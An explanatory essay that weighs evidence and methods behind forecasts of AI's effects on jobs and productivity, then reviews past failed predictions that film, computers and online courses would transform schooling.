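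In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not worsened relative to unemployment among other workers. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (2026) reports that McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, a forecast that readers can check in July 2027. His explanation was that AI's abilities are uneven and that no occupation consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles. He accepted, however, that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened. His conclusion was awkward for his chief executive, which makes it somewhat more credible, although a company that sells AI also benefits from saying that AI is not causing unemployment.

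Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI where it should be easiest to find, among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. They used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in those months, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant increase in unemployment in any comparison, even after adding people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

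This seems to contradict the Stanford study because the two sets of researchers counted different things. A graduate who wants to be a programmer but takes a job in a café is not counted as a young programmer or as unemployed. A household survey also includes few recent graduates in any one month, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a modest increase.

Pay might also fall instead of employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found no effect on employment across 321 occupations but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in those that used AI most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found instead that employers adjusted the number of young workers but not their base pay. The Apollo result looks doubtful in one respect, because the decline was largest among low-paid service workers. Their pay had risen unusually fast during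 the staff shortages after the pandemic, and its growth would probably have slowed even without AI.

### Separating AI from interest rates and the pandemic boom

The United States Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and rates passed 5% in 2023. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and now had to pay more to finance their expansion. They employ many programmers and customer service staff, whose jobs are also highly exposed to AI. Any hiring freeze hurts new graduates most, so the fact that young people suffered more than their older colleagues doesn't show that AI was responsible.

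Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the decline came too early for AI to be the cause. They are economists at Google, another company that sells AI. They calculate that almost half of the total fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused this, companies would have had to try a new chatbot, decide it could replace junior staff and change their hiring plans within about six months. This is a strong objection to blaming AI for the early part of the fall, but a much weaker one for the later part, when the models were better and more companies used them.

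The Stanford researchers answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They accept that interest rates affect employment overall, but find them a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed occupations. In their August revision, the gap persisted after they controlled for how sensitive each occupation was to rising rates and whether its work could be done remotely. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, yet the gap was still widening in 2026. Rates may take a long time to affect hiring, but they become less plausible as the main cause the longer the gap keeps growing.

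The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes most of young people's difficulties to the business cycle (the economy's usual alternation between growth and slowdown) and a meaningful share to rising demand for AI skills. The researchers measured that demand by searching job advertisements for skills such as machine learning. They suggest that employers now ask more of new recruits, which shuts out young people who lack those skills. AI can therefore make a first job harder to get even if it has not replaced workers.

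### What would confirm or refute the forecast by 2030

A fair test needs two numbers for the forecast itself and a third for the cause.

| Measure | Latest figure | What the forecast requires by May 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 4.0% (November 2026) | At least 10% |
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, compared with less exposed peers | 19% lower (June 2026) | Nearly 60% lower |
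| Unemployment among exposed workers, compared with others | No relative increase (July 2026) | A clear relative increase |

The unemployment rate is the easiest part of the forecast to check. To reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 250,000 a month from the end of 2026. That is possible, since the rate doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years after December 2007. But according to Carbonaro, the published forecasts for 2027 range from 4.1% at J.P. Morgan to 4.5% at the Congressional Budget Office. If these forecasts are right, almost all of the increase would have to come in the two and a half years before May 2030.

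The Stanford figure is only a rough substitute for a count of entry-level office jobs, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates it monthly. In July 2025, young people's employment in exposed occupations was already 15% below that of their peers. If half of the remaining jobs disappeared while their peers' employment held steady, the gap would grow to 57.5%. If the gap instead kept growing at the pace of the past year, it would reach about 36% in May 2030. That would be a severe loss for a generation of graduates, but well short of Amodei's forecast. The pace may not stay constant, however, because he expects AI's abilities to grow exponentially.

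The third measure matters most in a recession, which could push unemployment to 10% even if AI had no effect. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should rise much more among accountants and programmers than among roofers and cooks, and it should stay higher after the economy recovers.

The jobs could also disappear without the rise in unemployment that Amodei forecast, if the people who would have done them become nurses, electricians or shop assistants. Anthropic's framework recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the share of national income that goes to workers, all of which could worsen in that case. Wages are already falling behind prices. Average hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November 2026, while prices rose by nearly 4%.

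## How today's ten-year forecasts for jobs and growth are made

Amodei did not explain how he arrived at his figures of half of entry-level jobs and 10–20% unemployment. Economists who make ten-year forecasts usually explain their methods, so readers can see which assumptions matter most. Some add up the savings AI could bring on individual tasks, some convert an assumed rise in productivity into a number of displaced workers, and some ask a panel of experts.

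### Adding up savings task by task

Forecasts that estimate AI's effects task by task mostly start with the exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. Their human raters judged that ChatGPT alone could at least halve the time needed for about 15% of tasks. Adding tasks that would require extra software built around the model raised the total to 47%, so two-thirds of the exposure depended on that software.

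The raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew language models well but not most of the occupations, and they mostly rated general activities without knowing which job each belonged to. This is a problem when one activity covers very different work. For instance, software can complete a sale for an online shop, but a casino cashier has to hand over the money in person. Humans and GPT-4 chose the same class only about two-thirds of the time. Mouchel and colleagues note that researchers were still using the 2023 scores in 2026.

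To get from exposure to economic growth, a forecaster has to estimate how often using AI would be profitable and how much it would save. The best-known attempt is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which the economist Daron Acemoglu released as a working paper in 2024. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. If a technology cuts the cost of some tasks, the productivity of the whole economy rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving. For example, a 10% saving on tasks that make up 5% of the economy raises productivity by 0.5%.

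His calculation for the next ten years comes down to four numbers:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × labour's share of costs × saving on labour

Total factor productivity, a common measure of technical progress, is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Acemoglu assumed that 19.9% of tasks were exposed, based on the 2023 scores, and that employers could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. He also assumed that labour made up 57% of the costs and that the saving on labour would be 27%. The 27% figure came from early studies of call-centre workers and of people doing writing tasks.

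*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade. For every $100 of economic activity, AI could speed up tasks worth $19.90, but using it would be profitable for only $4.58 of that. Labour accounts for $2.61 of the $4.58, and AI would save 27% of that labour cost, or about 70 cents. These rounded inputs give a productivity gain of 0.70%, close to the paper's ceiling. American total factor productivity has recently grown by about 1% a year, so on this estimate ten years of AI would add about as much as eight months of ordinary growth.

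Acemoglu thought even that might be too high, because the early studies tested AI on tasks with clear right answers. He expected AI to save less on work that depends heavily on context, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough. Allowing for this lowered his ceiling to 0.53%.

### What happens when the inputs change

Because the formula is a product, doubling any one input doubles the result.

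| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Share worth automating doubles to 46% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour also doubles, to 54% | 2.8% |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating, with the original 27% saving | 3.1% |

The least reliable input is probably the 23%. It comes from a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. They asked whether an employer would save money by having a system built for a particular task. A small bakery, for example, would not save money by having one built to check ingredients. But a language model is a general product that millions of customers share, so using it for one more task costs much less, and the profitable share could be much higher.

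Acemoglu's 27% is also out of date. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with different language models. It extends the trend in the results ten years ahead to get a productivity effect of 175.1%. Multiplying this by the same 19.9% and 57% gives a total gain of about 20%, 28 times the total gain Acemoglu estimated.

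Better models account for only part of that difference. The new calculation leaves out the 23%, which in effect assumes that employers will use AI for every exposed task. Restoring it reduces the gain to 4.6%. The calculation also treats a 175% rise in output per hour as a 175% cut in costs, although costs can't fall by more than 100%. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs about 64% less time for each task. With a saving of 64% and the 23% restored, the gain is 1.7%, which is more than double Acemoglu's figure but far below 20%.

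Other economists have put newer numbers into the same framework. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects gains in productivity and output of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who started from the same exposure scores as Acemoglu, those of Eloundou and colleagues, but made different assumptions about adoption and profitability. Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, up to nearly 20 times Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07.

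*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a different complaint, that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. His formula covers existing tasks that AI makes cheaper, but not new products or faster scientific research. Faster research could matter more than anything in the formula, because it could raise growth year after year.

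That is a fair criticism of the paper's scope, but it doesn't show how large the missing effects will be. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economist Charles Jones and others on why they might be modest. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. If AI made the design instantaneous, the whole process would be only 20% shorter, because testing would be a bottleneck. In a 2026 model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate research as well as production, but the tasks that still need people hold back growth.

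### From productivity to displaced workers

The number of jobs lost when productivity rises depends on how much more customers buy. If workers produce 15% more, firms need only 1/1.15, or 87%, of their staff when sales stay the same, but all of them when sales also rise by 15%. To turn a productivity forecast into a jobs forecast, the forecaster has to decide where between these extremes the economy will end up, and how many of the surplus workers will move to other tasks without losing their jobs.

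The investment bank Goldman Sachs has increased its estimate of how many American workers AI could displace. Its economists assume that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15% in the United States and other developed economies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that in August 2025 they expected this to displace 6% to 7% of American workers if companies adopted AI widely, with a range of 3% to 14%. By June 2026 Joseph Briggs, one of the economists, put the figure at about 9%, or 15 million workers over a decade. In October he wrote that AI could displace up to 9%, and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%.

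The bank kept its assumption about AI's productivity gains at 15%, but raised its estimate of job displacement by well over a third because it changed how it derives displacement from those gains. The new estimate is within the range it gave in 2025, which shows how uncertain that step is.

Briggs thinks the timing of job losses from AI will depend on recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed level while the economy was growing but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. He also found that in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, each percentage-point rise in national unemployment was accompanied by an extra 4% fall in employment over five years.

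The effect on the unemployment rate depends heavily on when people lose their jobs. If 15 million people lose their jobs evenly over ten years and each takes six months to find another, about 750,000 of them are unemployed at any one time, which adds roughly 0.4 percentage points to the rate. If half of them instead lose their jobs during a two-year recession and each takes a year to find work, about 3.75 million are unemployed at once, which adds more than two points. If Briggs is right that job losses will cluster in recessions, his forecast will be hard to score. A lack of layoffs in good years would not count against it, and in a recession it would be difficult to tell which losses were due to AI.

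In *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate how many workers might have to change occupation. They expect automation to reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million American jobs over the next decade, and growth to create demand for more than 40 million. Much of this change would happen within occupations, as people stop doing some tasks and start doing others. About 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, might have to change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast employers automate and how much that reduces the demand for labour.

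The prediction that there will be more jobs in 2035 than today depends on a small difference between two large estimates, the number of jobs created and the number lost. If growth creates 15% fewer jobs than McKinsey expects, about 34 million instead of 40 million, the total number of jobs falls. The estimate of jobs created also includes new kinds of work that nobody can yet describe. Leaving them out would repeat the mistake British union researchers made in 1979, but there is no reliable way to count them.

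Even if there are enough jobs, displaced workers may not be able to get them. Ramírez and colleagues calculate that only about one in seven of these workers could change jobs with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential, such as a nursing licence. Most of the declining jobs are in the bottom two-fifths of the pay scale, and many are in offices and shops.

McKinsey's displacement forecasts have not risen as the technology has improved. In 2023 it expected at least 12 million American workers to have to change occupation by the end of 2030, according to *Women will be more likely to be forced to switch occupations* (Miller, 2023). The 2026 estimate is slightly lower, for a date about five years later. It is also far below McKinsey's estimate of what machines could do. McKinsey Global Institute's *How workers will adapt in the AI era* estimates that existing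 technology could in theory automate tasks that take up more than half of all American working hours.

Employers' own plans are not much help in forecasting job losses. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of the people it surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% of those surveyed in 2026 said it had. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected cuts in the following year. The 2025 forecasts looked only one year ahead and came from people who may have some say in hiring, yet the share reporting cuts was less than half the share that had expected them.

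### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects much less upheaval. It projects that American employment will grow 3.1%, from 170.0 million in 2024 to 175.2 million in 2034. This is far below the 13.0% growth of the previous decade, but the Bureau attributes the slowdown largely to an ageing population.

It does expect AI to affect particular jobs:

| Occupation | Projected change in jobs, 2024–34 |
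|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −5.5% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −5.1% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.9% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +0.2% |
| Interpreters and translators | +1.7% |
| Radiologists | +2.7% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | +10.1% |

Four of the 22 broad occupational groups are expected to shrink, by about 1.2 million jobs in total. Office and administrative support is expected to lose the most, about 760,000 jobs, or 3.9%. The 1.2 million total is not directly comparable with McKinsey's 11 million, because growing occupations within each group offset declining ones, but the two organisations clearly expect very different changes over the decade.

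The Bureau projects little disruption largely because of the assumptions it makes. It assumes full employment in 2034 so that the results show long-term changes in the mix of jobs rather than the business cycle. Its method therefore cannot produce a forecast of mass unemployment. The Bureau also assumes that technology will change the economy at its historical pace, which has usually been slower than technologists expected, and it acknowledges that its methods "are not designed to account for rapid change". The projections are a good guide to what will happen if AI resembles earlier technologies, but they don't provide evidence that it will.

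### Asking economists, forecasters and AI experts

The most detailed survey of expert opinion comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the questions. They also had to explain their reasoning and could win prizes for good explanations.

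The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the participants as "leading economists". That is generous, since only two of the 69 came from the list of very well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners. About 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups, which changed the results little. But weighting by experience and continent cannot correct for people who took part because they already had strong views about AI.

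The survey separates AI's future abilities from its effects on the economy. Respondents first gave probabilities to three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability, whether or not anyone was using it.

| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
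| Moderate | Do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Outperform all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers; help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, people from the AI industry and policy research gave 62%, and superforecasters gave 55%. These probabilities don't reflect anything that happened after February 2026.

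Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, once allowing for all their uncertainty about AI and once assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the economists' median forecasts. Growth figures for 2030 and 2050 are annual averages over the preceding five years.

| Measure | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of economic output (GDP) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
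| Growth of total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation rate | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

Economists' median forecast for the unemployment rate in 2030 was 5%, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. They expected people to leave the labour force instead, partly by retiring. To estimate AI's share of the decline in labour force participation, Karger and colleagues compared the forecasts for 2050 under slow AI progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%). The difference of 4.2 percentage points is equivalent to 11 million of about 270 million American adults, which they round to 10 million people. They caution that the slow and rapid scenarios would probably differ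 in other ways too.

The economists were far from sure of these medians. Under rapid progress, their 80% credible intervals for growth were 1.2% to 5.5% in 2030 and 1.0% to 7.0% in 2050. The typical economist therefore saw a one-in-ten chance of growth below each range and the same chance of growth above it. Growth of 1.0% in 2050 would be less than half the recent rate, even with AI that outperforms people at most things. For participation, InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives intervals of 54.7% to 62.3% in 2030 and 45.5% to 61.0% in 2050. At the low end of the 2050 range, fewer than half of adults would be working or looking for work.

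The survey also asked which occupations would grow by 2030. Economists were most optimistic about personal care, personal services and health professionals, and most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between these answers and the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The economists evidently considered much more than whether a language model can speed up a job's tasks.

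### Why economists expect capable AI and ordinary growth

A forecaster can expect AI that can do a week's programming and still forecast growth of 2.5%, partly because the forecast is an average across scenarios, and an unlikely scenario changes the average little unless it is extreme. For example, if growth is 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.4% otherwise, a 14% chance of rapid progress gives expected growth of 0.14 × 3.3 + 0.86 × 2.4, or about 2.5%.

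Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. They forecast that Americans would use generative AI in only a tenth of working hours in 2030. Some thought work that only people could do would hold back the rest of the economy, as in Jones's models. Others expected shortages of electricity, chips and data centres, or thought an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars would cancel out some of the gains from AI.

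The headline figures are a little less conservative than they look. Eight of nine comparable forecasts by government agencies, banks and others put growth in the late 2020s at 1.9% to 2.1%, below the economists' 2.5%. A labor force participation rate of 58.3% in 2050 would be about four points below the Congressional Budget Office's projection.

Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to make scientific discoveries that outweigh these obstacles. Experts from AI companies and policy organisations forecast growth of 5.3% in 2050 under rapid progress, with an interval of 2.3% to 9.3%. Some economists outside the survey discuss growth far above any surveyed group's median forecast. If AI can do research and build machines, the extra output funds more of both, which raises output again. Tom Davidson has discussed growth of around 30% a year, at which the economy would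 double in less than three years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of such "explosive" growth by 2100 at about even, if someone develops AI that can replace human labour in general.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who reviewed this debate in 2025, argued that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and largely agree about the economics. Karger and colleagues found the opposite: economists' answers varied more in how much growth they expected from rapid AI progress than in how likely they thought it was. The study could tell these disagreements apart because they affect overall forecasts differently. If two economists both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 25%, their overall forecasts differ by 0.2 percentage points. If both give it a 14% chance and still expect 2.4% growth without it,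 but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 10%, their forecasts differ by about one point.

That result depends on respondents picturing the rapid scenario as the survey described it, and some of their reasoning suggests they did not. Data centres and power stations take years to build, and firms take years to reorganise, so it is reasonable to expect modest growth from the moderate scenario. But in the rapid scenario, robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than people, and AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. A shortage of builders and managers could not hold growth down under those conditions, although slow permits, hostile voters and a shortage of raw materials still could.

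## Forecasts that film, computers and online courses would replace classrooms

Forecasts that a machine will transform schools within ten years are more than a century old. In 1913 Thomas Edison, whose company made films and projectors, told an interviewer that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" because film could teach every branch of human knowledge. According to *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*, he expected the school system to be "completely changed inside of ten years".

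Edison's deadline was therefore 1923. In 1922 he still predicted that film would largely replace textbooks "in a few years". In a later passage, quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2014), he predicted that textbooks would stop being the main means of teaching in another ten years, and complained that educators had "failed to respond" to his films. *Edison touts educational films in The New York Times* attributes his enthusiasm partly to the money he had at stake.

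Teachers did come to use films, but as an occasional supplement to their lessons. They had to find a film that suited the lesson, get hold of the school's projector and make it work. *Computers Meet Classroom*, by the education historian Larry Cuban, describes similar hopes and disappointments with radio in the 1920s and 1930s and television in the 1950s and 1960s.

### A computer tutor for every child

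The Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes predicted in *The Uses of Computers in Education* (1966) that "in a few more years" millions of schoolchildren would have a personal tutor "as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle". Unlike Edison, he had results from his own experiments.

He described three kinds of teaching program. The simplest gave pupils practice in what a teacher had already taught. At a school near Stanford, each child spent five to ten minutes a day at a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter connected to the university's computer by telephone. The computer typed about 20 arithmetic exercises at one of five levels of difficulty. A child who got more than 80% right moved up a level the next day, and one who got less than 60% right moved down. "Tutorial" programs were meant to teach new material by themselves and call a teacher when a child got stuck. "Dialogue" programs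 would let the child ask questions, but they existed only as early prototypes.

In one six-day trial of the practice exercises, correct answers rose from 53% to over 90%, and children took less than half as long to finish. But the trial had no comparison group, and children usually improve when they practise the same types of problem three times in a week. Suppes also said early comparisons with ordinary classes looked impressive.

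These results were about practice exercises, but a tutor like Aristotle would have to hold a conversation. Suppes recognised that this required a computer to understand the meaning of a sentence. Computers could not do that well until the language models of the 2020s, and researchers are now testing how useful those models are as tutors.

The programmes that followed had modest effects. Suppes and his colleagues later acknowledged that most studies found no significant difference between computer teaching and ordinary teaching, although small doses could help with basic skills. A more favourable 1991 review of 254 studies, by Chen-Lin Kulik and James Kulik, found that computer teaching raised test scores by an average of 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of pupils' scores). Schools mostly used computers alongside teachers.

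### The substitution curve

American schools spent more than $60 billion on computers in the two decades to 2008, with "hardly any impact", according to Clayton Christensen and Michael Horn in Education Next's *How Do We Transform Our Schools?* Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, was known for his theory of disruptive innovation, which holds that a cheap and inferior product can start by selling to people who would otherwise have nothing, improve, and eventually take over the main market. For example, teenagers bought Sony's first transistor radios, which sounded tinny, because they could not afford a better set.

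Christensen and Horn thought schools were wrong to add computers to ordinary lessons, and that online courses could instead start where schools offered nothing. A third of American high schools had no Advanced Placement courses (college-level courses for school pupils) in 2002–03, and many pupils who failed a course had no way to retake it. In *Disrupting Class* (2008), written with Curtis Johnson, Christensen and Horn forecast that about half of all high-school courses would be online by 2019. Reich (2020) writes in *A Failure to Disrupt* that Christensen also expected these courses to cost a third as much as ordinary ones and produce better results.

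The date came from a substitution curve, which assumes that a new product replaces an old one slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches the whole market. If *p* is the new product's share and *t* is the year, the curve is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of the new product's share to the old product's share. It rises in a straight line, so a forecaster can plot the early years and extend the line. When the new product has half the market, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

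Christensen and Horn counted 45,000 online enrolments in 2000 and about 1 million in 2007, which they said was 1% of all courses. The ratio of online to other courses in 2007 was therefore 1/99, or about 0.01, and its base-10 logarithm was −2.00. If the total number of courses had not changed, the online share in 2000 was 0.045%, which gives a logarithm of −3.35. The logarithm thus rose by 1.35 in seven years, or 0.193 a year. Based on these two points alone, it would reach zero, meaning half of all courses were online, a little over ten years later, in 2017. The line in the book was slightly less steep and reached that level in 2019.

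A small change in the slope makes a large difference. *Table 218.20* (2019), from NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, gives survey counts of enrolments in distance courses in public schools. Enrolments rose from 317,000 in 2002–03 to 507,000 in 2004–05 and 1.8 million in 2009–10, an increase of about 28% a year.

| Annual growth in the ratio after 2007 | Online share in 2019 | Year online courses reach half |
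|---|---|---|
| 56% (from the 2000 and 2007 figures) | 68% | 2017 |
| 47% (implied by the book's forecast) | 50% | 2019 |
| 28% (from the official surveys) | 17% | 2025 |

The official surveys used a broader definition of a distance course, and broadened it further in 2009–10. Even so, 317,000 enrolments in 2002–03 are hard to reconcile with 45,000 in 2000. The earlier figure may have been too low, which would have made growth look faster than it was.

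A more basic weakness of the method is that a product that will never get beyond 10% of the market can come very close to passing the book's test for whether a disruption is under way. The test, quoted in *Forecasting the flip* (2009), is whether the first four or five points lie on a line. On an S-curve that levels off at 10%, growth has slowed by only a tenth when the product reaches a 1% share, too little to notice in rough data. A straight line up to 2007 therefore could not show whether online courses would take over high schools or just fill the gaps in what they offered.

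### How many courses were online by 2019

Nobody counted online courses nationally in 2019, but the share was clearly far below half. In a survey of parents reported in NCES's *Table 218.16* (2019), 6.6% of high-school pupils took any course online in 2016. Even if each of them took half their courses that way, the share of courses would be 3.3%. Education Week cites a higher estimate for 2014–15 of 4.5 million online courses, excluding those at full-time online schools, or about 4.5% of the total that Christensen and Horn used. González (2020), in *Online Learning*, reports that 1.56% of course enrolments across all grades in Washington State were online in 2018–19.

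A national share of 2% to 5% seems likely. The book's curve would have reached that level between 2009 and 2011.

About half of public high schools offered online courses before the pandemic, according to NCES's *Online courses*, but in nearly half of those schools, no more than a tenth of pupils took one. Counting only the schools that offered online courses would have made the forecast look correct.

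Horn has defended the forecast on different grounds. In Education Next's *Avoid The Hype*, the forecasters explained that at least 90% of the online learning they meant would take place in "blended" settings, which combine online and face-to-face teaching. Horn (2023), in *Post-COVID, cramming edtech in schools goes wild*, called the prediction "largely right", citing a 2019 survey in which 58% of teachers used educational technology on most days or every day. This is a much weaker claim than the original. A teacher who projects a worksheet every morning counts as a user, and in 2008 Christensen and Horn had treated such use as evidence that computers had changed nothing.

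Horn did admit to "magical thinking" about what would follow. The book expected pupils, parents and teachers to build and share their own lessons online, and schools to reorganise around those lessons. He now accepts that the use of digital tools could grow without schools reorganising.

Watson (2019), in *Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right*, points out that the people who use a school's courses don't choose them. A teenager could buy a Sony radio without asking anyone, but a pupil who prefers an online algebra course needs the agreement of the school, which answers to a board, a state legislature and voters.

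Pass rates also do not support the forecast that online courses would improve results. In Washington, pupils passed 79% of their online courses and 90% of other courses. In Michigan, pupils who took virtual courses passed 55% of them but 76% of their other courses, according to Michigan Virtual's *Michigan's K-12 Virtual Learning Effectiveness Report 2018-19*. Pupils often take a course online because they have already failed it in class, so these gaps may overstate the harm done by online courses.

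### Open online courses and the ten universities

Supporters of massive open online courses, or MOOCs, soon adopted Christensen's theory, as e-Literate describes. A MOOC is a course that anyone can join over the internet, usually for free. In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, who had led Google's self-driving car project, opened his Stanford course on AI to the public, and about 160,000 people enrolled. He then co-founded a company, Udacity, to offer more courses.

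In 2012 Thrun told Wired that in ten years job applicants would boast of their Udacity degrees. He also said that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education, and that Udacity had "a shot at being one of them" (quoted in Hack Education's *Minding the Future*, 2013).

The fifty-year forecast runs until 2062. The world has roughly 20,000 universities and colleges. For that number to fall to ten in fifty years at a steady rate, about 14% would have to close every year, and more than three-quarters would have closed by 2022. Nothing like that happened, and there is no sign of it so far, though the closures could all come later. By 2022 some applicants did list Udacity "nanodegrees", certificates for short courses in job skills.

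Udacity's trial with ordinary students went badly. MIT Technology Review's *Sebastian Thrun on the Future of Learning* (2013) notes that some Udacity courses carried college credit for $150. At San Jose State University, the first three online courses each had a pass rate of 51% or lower, compared with at least 74% for the campus versions. Many of the online students were still in high school or had failed the subject before, and results improved that summer, when more of the students already had degrees. Thrun told Fast Company in late 2013 that "we have a lousy product".

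The best data on MOOCs come from a 2019 study in Science by Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente. They examined all the courses that Harvard and MIT offered on edX from 2012 to 2018, which had 12.7 million registrations by 5.6 million people. In 2017–18 only about 3% of participants completed their course, and completion rates had not improved in six years. About half of those who registered never opened the course, so the 3% partly reflects how easy it was to sign up. Among people who paid for a certificate, 46% finished.

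Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente found that MOOC companies had turned to helping universities sell online professional degrees. In 2014, Udacity had helped Georgia Tech start one of the most successful of these degrees, a master's in computer science that cost less than $7,000 and grew to more than 10,000 students. Most of the students were adults who already had degrees and jobs, and Georgia Tech still taught the courses and awarded the degree.

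### School closures in 2020

All these forecasters could blame schools for adopting the technology slowly. The pandemic removed that obstacle in spring 2020, when 77% of American public schools moved classes online, according to the National Center for Education Statistics.

The Netherlands was a favourable place to try learning from home, since schools closed for only eight weeks and nearly every home had fast internet. Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen compared test results for about 350,000 primary pupils before and after the closure with results from earlier years. The pupils fell behind by about a fifth of a school year, roughly the length of the closure, so they had learned little or nothing at home. Children of less educated parents lost up to 60% more than average.

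Some schools in the United States reopened much sooner than others. In a study of 2.1 million pupils, Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues found that those who spent most of 2020–21 at home fell behind in maths by about half a school year, while those who were in class for nearly all of it fell behind by about a fifth. Schools that stayed closed longer may have differed in other ways, but both groups of pupils lived through the pandemic.

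These results come from emergency teaching that teachers had to improvise within days, so a well-designed online course might do better. But they show that access to lessons on a screen was not enough for most children.

A school also keeps children safe while their parents work, feeds many of them, makes them turn up and start their work, and puts them with friends and an adult who may notice when something is wrong. The Michigan data suggest how much this routine matters. Online study worked reasonably well for pupils who were already succeeding at school. Part-time online pupils who passed all their classroom courses also passed 82% of their online ones, while those who had failed three or more classroom courses passed only 39%.

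The Digital Learning Collaborative's *Snapshot 2019* (2019) concluded that no successful large-scale programme in the United States worked without teachers, and that most pupils and parents wanted a physical place to learn. The Collaborative's members include companies that sell online courses, so they had no reason to exaggerate the need for teachers or the demand for physical schools.

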